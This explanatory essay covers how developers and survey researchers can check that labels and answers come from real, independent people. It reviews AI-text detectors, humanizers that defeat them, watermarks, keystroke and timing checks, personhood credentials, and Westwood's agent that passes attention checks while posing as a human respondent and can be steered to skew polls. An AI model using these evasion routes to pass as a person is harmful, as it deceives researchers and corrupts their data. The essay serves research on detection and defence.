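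Clearer instructions may not make copying easier to detect. When Nakamura and colleagues rewrote the rules for one task, agreement among the students rose from 0.27 to 0.64, but most of the recent models also agreed more with the students. A developer collecting factual labels can ask people about only the texts on which models disagree. But when two people prefer different answers, there is no rule to clarify, so the developer still needs to know whether a person made the choice.

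## Proving that an answer comes from a person

A developer can ask for evidence of where each answer came from instead of inferring copying from patterns in the labels. That evidence can support four claims: that a human entered the answer, that the annotator has only one account, that a person wrote the words, and that the answer reports the annotator's own judgement. Any of these can be true while the others are false. For example, an annotator who types out a chatbot's answer from her phone is a human using her only account, but a chatbot wrote the words. Someone who tells a chatbot her opinion and pastes in the polished version submits machine-written text that reports her own judgement.

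| Claim | Evidence that bears on it | What can still be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| A human wrote the text | Text classifiers, watermarks | The writer followed a payer's script |
| A human was at the keyboard | Keystrokes, pasting, timing, attention checks | The human copied a chatbot |
| The account belongs to one unique person | Identity documents, biometric scans, personhood credentials | Someone else is using the account |
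| The judgement is that person's own | Supervision, follow-up questions, statistical comparison with other answers | The payer gave instructions beforehand |

### Classifiers and their error rates

A text classifier gives each passage a score, and its user chooses the score above which a passage counts as machine-written. Some classifiers learn from labeled examples of human and machine writing. Others measure perplexity, which is how hard the text is for a language model to predict. Language models mostly generate likely words, so their text tends to have low perplexity, but so does simple human prose.

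The research group Epoch AI tested the June 2026 versions of three commercial AI-text detectors on passages of about 500 words. The human-written passages all predated ChatGPT. Three recent models wrote the rest, either from a prompt of a few words or from five sample passages by an author they had to imitate.

| Detector | Human passages wrongly flagged | AI text missed, simple prompt | AI text missed, imitating an author |
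|---|---|---|---|
| Pangram | 0 of 495 | 0 of 297 | 30 of 297 (10%) |
| GPTZero | 0 of 495 | 2 of 297 | 32 of 297 (11%) |
| Originality.ai | 19 of 495 (4%) | 1 of 297 | 53 of 297 (18%) |

Zero errors in 495 passages is consistent with a true error rate of up to about 0.6%, or somewhat more because the passages came from only 99 authors. They were established writers, whose prose may be easier to recognize as human than an annotator's two-sentence explanation.

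Detectors have less evidence to use when a text is short. *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection* (Jabarian and Imas, 2025) tested detectors on passages of under 50 words. One of them, Pangram, wrongly flagged at most 2.5% of the human-written passages in any genre. On short product reviews, it missed at most 1.5% of the AI-written ones, while GPTZero missed between 1.5% and 13%, depending on which model wrote them. Originality.ai did not score some passages because they were too short. Pangram did well, but the models tested date from 2025 or earlier and were not instructed to imitate a particular person.

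Detector results are harder to interpret when people use a language model to edit their writing. Karr, Khvatskii and colleagues (2026), in *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity*, had a language model improve the prose of 642 published abstracts. Pangram flagged 64% of the edited abstracts from 2013–2015 and 80% of those from 2023–2025, and GPTZero flagged 38% and 49%. Neither flagged any of the unedited abstracts from the earlier period. A flag on an edited abstract is arguably correct about the wording, since a model did rewrite it, but it doesn't show whose ideas the abstract contains. A developer who rejects every flagged explanation would lose sincere opinions from annotators who only wanted help with their English.

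Karr and colleagues then ran the AI-written versions through Undetectable AI, a "humanizer", or program that rewrites text to evade detectors. Pangram and GPTZero missed more than 96% of the rewritten text. Jabarian and Imas had found that Pangram caught almost all text rewritten by a different humanizer, StealthGPT, while GPTZero missed about half. Evidently, a detector that works against one humanizer can miss text rewritten by another.

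Detectors have a history of mistaking non-native English for machine writing. *Computational Approaches to Understanding Large Language Model Impact on Writing* (2025) recounts an early test in which seven detectors misclassified more than half of the essays by non-native speakers taking an English exam. The detectors flagged fewer of the essays after ChatGPT improved their word choice. According to *The Misclassification of Autistic Writing as AI-Generated* (2026), the detection company Turnitin later reported that its tool treated native and non-native speakers differently only on texts of under 300 words. Most written answers from annotators are shorter than that.

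*Style as a Confound* (Park, Jeong and Kim, 2026) tested 13 publicly available detectors on manuscripts by non-native academics. On manuscripts written before ChatGPT, the detectors' false-positive rates ranged from 0% to 100%. Professional editing by humans raised one detector's rate from 25% to 32% and cut another's from 17% to 8%. The manuscripts came from the editing company Wordvice, which employs one of the researchers. The study did not include Pangram or GPTZero. It used each detector's standard settings, so a rate of 100% may mostly reflect a badly chosen threshold. A rate of 0% doesn't prove that a detector is good either, because one that never flags anything would have the same rate.

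Some detectors also return a "mixed" verdict. Counting it as a detection can catch more AI text but also flag more human text. In Epoch AI's test, doing so would have reduced Pangram's misses on imitated text from 10% to 6%. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) found that counting GPTZero's mixed and low-confidence verdicts as detections increased its false positives about tenfold.

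### Watermarks

A watermark is a statistical pattern that a model's developer deliberately adds to its text. In one common design, a secret key and the preceding words divide the vocabulary into two halves, "green" and "red", before the model chooses each word. The model then slightly favors green words, which anyone with the key can count later. In 200 words of ordinary text, about 100 would be green. Finding 140 is strong evidence of the watermark, because chance would produce at least that many in fewer than one in ten million passages. A 20-word answer with 14 green words has the same proportion, but chance would produce at least that many about 6% of the time.

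Retyping doesn't remove a watermark, since the words stay the same, but paraphrasing can. Watermarking also depends on the model's developer, so an annotator can avoid it by using a model without a watermark. Anyone who runs an open model on their own computer can switch the watermark off. A watermark is therefore more useful for confirming that a particular model wrote a passage than for showing that a person did.

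Neither method works on a choice between answer A and answer B. The letter A is the same whether the annotator chose it herself or followed a chatbot's advice, and a watermark could only affect the choice by changing which answer the chatbot recommends. The same is true of ratings and thumbs-up clicks, which make up much of the data that reward models learn from.

### Whether better models make detection impossible

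*Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?* (2023) proved a limit on how well any detector can do. The limit depends on the total variation distance, TV, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that human and machine writing give to any event. TV is 0 if the two kinds of writing are statistically identical and 1 if they never overlap. *Decoding the AI Pen* (2024) gives the formula:

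AUROC ≤ 1/2 + TV − TV²/2

AUROC is the same measure as the AUC used for the annotator scores, so 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. With a TV of 0.9, the best detector could reach an AUROC of 0.995. The limit is 0.875 with a TV of 0.5, and 0.595 with a TV of 0.1. If models learn to write more like people, both TV and the limit fall.

The formula also applies to choices. If people choose the shorter of two answers 70% of the time and a chatbot chooses it 90% of the time, TV is 0.2 and the limit is 0.68. The best a detector can actually do with one such choice is 0.60.

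*On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection* (2023) replies that a detector often has more than one sample. Unless human and machine output are exactly alike, enough independent samples from one source will distinguish them. *Towards Possibilities & Impossibilities of AI-generated Text Detection* (2023) illustrates this with a Twitter account, which usually has many posts to examine. In the example above, 50 choices from one annotator would make the person and the chatbot much easier to tell apart. A typical person would pick the shorter answer about 35 times and the chatbot about 45 times, which gives an AUROC of about 0.995. The number of samples needed grows with 1/TV², so it quadruples when the distance halves.

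This reply assumes that the developer knows how both people and the model answer. *AI Detectors Fail Diverse Student Populations* (2026) objects that human writers differ, so there is no single human pattern to test against. An honest annotator who likes short answers might also choose them 45 times out of 50, and more samples would only make her look more like the chatbot. Annotators who consult a chatbot on only some questions are a further difficulty, because their answers have two sources.

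Epoch AI's results suggest that the text models write by default in 2026 is still easy to distinguish from human prose, at least at 500 words, despite the theoretical limit on detection. The imitation test fits the theory better, since detectors missed more model-written text when the models had a human style to copy.

### Looking at all of a person's answers

Wang, Mamaev and Leckie tested whether having several answers from one person helps detect AI use in practice (*Towards Detecting AI-Assisted Responses in Online Surveys*, 2026). They had language models answer the open questions from three surveys conducted before 2020. In the hardest version, an AI agent received a description of a real respondent's style, mood and interests, filled in the whole survey as that person, and decided which questions to skip.

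Existing detectors did well when a model wrote answers from the question alone, with top AUROCs of 0.79 to 0.93. Against the agents, the best detector for each setting had an average AUROC of 0.61. At a threshold that wrongly flags 1% of people, these detectors caught 4.5% of the agents. If agents filled in 100 of 1,000 surveys, a developer using that threshold would flag about nine people and four or five agents.

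The researchers then ignored the wording and looked for four habits across a respondent's answers. Agents answered more optional questions than people did, wrote answers of more even length, rarely gave very short ones, and stayed slightly closer to the question. Comparing these habits with those of five people known to be human raised the average AUROC to 0.75 and caught 15.5% of the agents at the same threshold. When the researchers told agents to skip questions and write less, the AUROC fell to 0.56 on one survey. The researchers did not test Pangram or GPTZero, which might have done better than the detectors they used, which were mostly open.

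### Keystrokes, pasting and timing

A web page can record how an answer is entered as well as what it says. *Chatbots Are Undermining Crowdsourced Research in the Behavioral Sciences* used software that flagged anyone who pasted text or pressed too few keys for the length of their answer. The researchers then checked by hand whether the recorded keys could have produced the answer. These records give an accused participant something specific to dispute, unlike a text detector's score. But they show only that the text came from elsewhere. The participants identified this way were more than twice as likely as others to share a location with another participant, so some may have had a person helping them.

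Pasting alone is weak evidence that an answer was machine-written. In the 2023 summary experiment, Veselovsky and colleagues found that workers had pasted something into 41 of the 46 summaries, but the stricter setting of their classifier marked only 15 as machine-written. Many workers had pasted phrases from the abstract they were summarizing, so a better check compares the pasted text with the task's material. An annotator who retypes an answer from a second screen leaves no paste record.

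Timing has similar limits. A choice five seconds after two 400-word answers appear shows that the annotator didn't read them, because reading 800 words takes about three minutes. A slow choice shows very little, since the annotator may have spent the time consulting a chatbot. *Online behavioral studies are vulnerable to agentic AI* describes a related mistake. Its researchers had suggested, partly from response-time patterns, that bots had entered one of their Prolific datasets, but they later accepted a critic's demonstration that the patterns could not establish this.

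Attention checks are questions that anyone who reads them can answer, such as an instruction to select "strongly agree". Small models can now pass them. *The Race between Agentic AI Capabilities and Data Quality Control* (Panda, Chona and colleagues, 2026) tested agents based on three open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters on a survey built for the study. All three passed the attention checks on the text and image pages every time. The 600 runs took about three hours on one computer, or 18 seconds each. The survey had no commercial defenses against bots, and its code helped the agents by labeling every field and listing the permitted answers.

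### Westwood's artificial respondent

*The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research* (Westwood, 2025) reports the best-known test of these checks. Sean Westwood, a political scientist at Dartmouth College, built an agent that takes surveys while posing as a person. One part of the agent reads the page and enters the answers, imitating human reading speeds, mouse movements and typing errors. The other part, OpenAI's model o4-mini, decides what to answer. For each survey, the model received an invented age, income, education, state and political affiliation, and it kept a record of its earlier answers to stay consistent.

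Westwood gave the agent 20 attention checks 300 times each. The agent passed all but 10 of the 6,000 (99.8%). It also declined 97.7% of tasks that are easy for a language model but hard for most people, such as reciting the Constitution exactly. Less convincingly, it named 74.8% of US state capitals, which Westwood considers unrealistically high for a typical person.

The agent was also easy to steer. When asked to name America's main military rival, it chose China 86.3% of the time. After Westwood added one sentence telling it never to answer negatively about China, the figure fell to 11.7%. He calculated that 10 to 52 such respondents could have changed which candidate led in each of seven national polls from the last week of the 2024 presidential campaign. The polls averaged about 1,600 respondents, and the race was close. Using the agent to complete a survey cost about $0.05, while a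 respondent is typically paid $1.50.

The 99.8% measures only whether the model chose acceptable answers. To save time, Westwood generated the experimental answers without the part of the agent that imitates typing and mouse movements. He demonstrated the complete process separately, including on survey pages that displayed a badge for Google's bot protection, but he did not measure how often a platform would catch the agent. He also did not enter it in a commercial panel, where it would have needed accounts and invitations.

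Survey companies and their allies focused on that gap. In *Reply to Westwood*, Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026) distinguish between people who get help from a chatbot, agents that complete one survey when someone gives them the link, and agents that remain undetected in a panel for months. They argue that Westwood had shown only the second kind, while panels track accounts, devices and behavior over time. Westwood published the code that generates the answers but withheld the scripts that submit them, though the reply complains that he withheld his code. One of the reply's authors works for Prolific and another used to advise it.

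CloudResearch's *The AI Bot Threat to Survey Research* called the finding alarming but said the company was not yet seeing such agents on its own platform. This is reassuring only if the company's tools would have recognized them. Verasight's *Solving the “existential threat of large language models to online survey research”* (2025) accepted the danger of biased results and said solutions existed.

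Prolific released a check for AI agents in February 2026. *Authenticity checks* (Gordon, 2026) reports 100% accuracy in internal testing. Retraction Watch reports that in a later study the check correctly classified all 125 surveys completed by agents and all 124 completed by people. If those results were independent, the true error rate for each group could still be as high as 2.4%. The 125 surveys also came from only five agents, so they don't show how well the check would detect an agent designed to evade it. Westwood objects that outside researchers cannot test the tool.

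The size of the problem in real panels remains disputed. Bradley, Prolific's chief executive, calls the threat "more hypothetical than empirical" on the platforms that researchers use. The study that found failure rates of 6% to 41% across seven platforms also tested people in person, and 2.4% of them failed. *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms* implies that agents supplied about 4% of responses on the best platform and 40% on the worst, after allowing for that error rate and assuming that the tests caught every agent. Those figures are too high if careless people fail the tests more often than supervised volunteers do.

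### Proving that an account belongs to one person

Even perfect bot detection would not stop one person from using 20 accounts. A platform can ask for identity documents, but then it learns each annotator's name, and the operator of a public forum or leaderboard may not want that information. A personhood credential is meant to show that its holder is a real person to whom the issuer has given no other credential, without revealing who that person is. A government could issue one after checking a passport, or a private organization could use a body measurement.

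World ID is the best-known biometric scheme. Tools for Humanity, a company that OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman helped to found, developed it around a scanning device called the Orb. In its original design, the process works as follows:

1. The Orb photographs a person's eyes, checks that they belong to a living human, and converts the pattern of each iris into a numerical code.
2. The system compares the code with those of everyone already enrolled, and refuses the newcomer if it finds a match.
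3. The person's phone creates a secret number. The system adds a scrambled version of it, which nobody can convert back, to a public list.
4. When a website asks for proof, the phone produces a zero-knowledge proof, a calculation that shows the secret belongs to someone on the list without revealing which entry is theirs.
5. The phone also sends a code calculated from the secret and the website's name. The same person always produces the same code on that site, so a second account would stand out. On another site the code is different, so the two sites can't use it to link her accounts.

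As a scheme grows, checking a newcomer against everyone already enrolled is more likely to produce a false match. Suppose two people's codes wrongly match once in a billion comparisons. A newcomer to a scheme with 10 million members then has about a 1% chance of being wrongly rejected as a duplicate. With a billion members, the chance is 63%. A worldwide scheme therefore needs a much lower error rate, which is the main argument for scanning irises instead of faces.

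Some people also go without a credential because they have eye injuries, live far from a scanner, lack identity papers or don't trust the issuer. If a developer accepted labels only from credential holders, the labels would represent the preferences of people without credentials less well.

The cryptography hides a person's name from websites, but enrollment still requires giving sensitive data to someone. People can't replace an iris after a leak the way they can a password. World has responded by splitting the iris codes into encrypted parts held by separate organizations, so that no single organization can read the codes. Regulators have still objected. Spain's data protection agency ordered a temporary halt to the scans in March 2024, and in January 2025 Brazil's agency stopped the company from paying people for scans because payment could undermine free consent.

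A credential can also be rented. The Association for Psychological Science's *The Biggest Threat to Online Data Collection Is Humans, Not Bots* describes Facebook posts in which people buy and sell Mechanical Turk worker IDs. Personhood credentials would make accounts scarcer, but a credential's owner could still hand over the phone that holds it. Even if the issuer required a face scan at each login, the owner could pass the scan and then let someone else take over. Westwood makes the same point about surveys, where an identity check can confirm who starts but not who finishes.

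Scarce credentials still make a campaign more expensive. A thousand ordinary accounts at $2 each would cost $2,000. If each account needed a credential borrowed from a different verified person for $20, the total would be $20,000. That might deter a prankster, but probably not a company promoting a product.

### From one person to one opinion

To treat 1,000 verified people as 1,000 independent opinions, a developer has to assume more than the credential proves.

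Credential checks assume that the credential's owner is the person answering. This assumption sometimes fails because there is a market in rented accounts, and a one-time identity check can't detect when it does. Repeated checks during a task would help, but they would somewhat reduce privacy.

An annotator also has to form the judgement herself, and a verified annotator can copy a chatbot as easily as an unverified one. In the Prolific study of donated ChatGPT histories, some workers used ChatGPT for their answers even though the platform checks identity. Keystroke records provide some evidence of whether an annotator composed a written answer herself, but almost none when she only selects an option.

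A rater has to report her own judgement honestly. If a manufacturer pays her to prefer answers that mention its lock, she may read both answers carefully, use no AI and still give the developer the manufacturer's opinion. Identity and behavioral checks would not detect this, but a payment record might if the developer could see it.

Finally, her judgement has to be separate from other people's. In the cyborg propaganda that Kunst and colleagues describe, verified citizens post centrally written messages. These citizens don't meet this condition even if they agree with every word.

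Small failures of these assumptions have a large combined effect. Suppose that one operator rents 50 of the 1,000 credentials, 100 owners copy the same chatbot, another 50 follow one payer's instructions, and the remaining 800 judge independently. If members of each of the first three groups always agree with one another, the average correlation is about 0.015 and the effective sample size is 63, even though all 1,000 credentials would pass the uniqueness check. If the developer could identify those three groups and count each as one opinion, it would have 803 independent opinions.

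Proof of personhood is still useful because it limits how many accounts one person can hold. Without it, one operator could create all 1,000 accounts. But it doesn't show how many different people or models wrote the answers, or how many parties paid for them.

### Better pay, in-house staff and supervision

The Prolific data on ChatGPT use don't show whether higher pay discourages copying, because better-paid tasks may also be harder. To measure the effect, a developer would have to vary pay at random for identical tasks.

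Somewhat stronger evidence supports paying more for a better-managed panel. *AI Agent Prevalence and Data Quality Across Multiple Online Sample Providers* compared 5,200 respondents from 10 platforms. Companies that recruit and manage their own participants supplied better data than marketplaces that combine participants from many sources, and the difference was several times larger than the effect of agents or AI assistance. The managed panels charged more but were cheapest per usable response. For example, $4 responses that are usable 90% of the time cost $4.44 per usable response, while $2 responses that are usable 40% of the time cost $5. Prolific, which runs such a panel, funded the study, and the Prolific participants in it had high approval ratings. The study compared whole platforms, so it can't separate the effect of pay from the effects of recruitment and screening.

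In-house annotators are easier to identify and train, and they stand to lose a permanent job rather than one small task. Some of the studies that Velutharambath and colleagues reviewed used in-house annotators or experts to avoid AI-written answers, but the review gives no measurement of the effect on copying. Employees also share managers, training and often a city. Twenty employees who each judge 5,000 pairs produce 100,000 labels, but those labels reflect only 20 people's tastes. This limited range matters more for learning what the public finds helpful than for checking legal citations.

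Supervising an annotator provides the most direct evidence that she did the task herself. She could work in an office without her phone, or on a computer that blocks other programs. Westwood thinks blocking software is impractical for ordinary surveys because many people take them on phones. Supervision may be affordable for paid annotation, since a supervisor who earns $30 an hour and watches ten people adds $3 an hour per annotator.

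A developer could supervise a random sample of annotators, give them the same questions as the rest, and compare the results. If 70% of supervised annotators preferred the shorter answers and 80% of unsupervised ones did, the difference might come from copying, or from people answering differently when someone is watching, for instance by hiding a taste for rude jokes. Supervision also can't reveal a payment or an instruction that an annotator received before the session.
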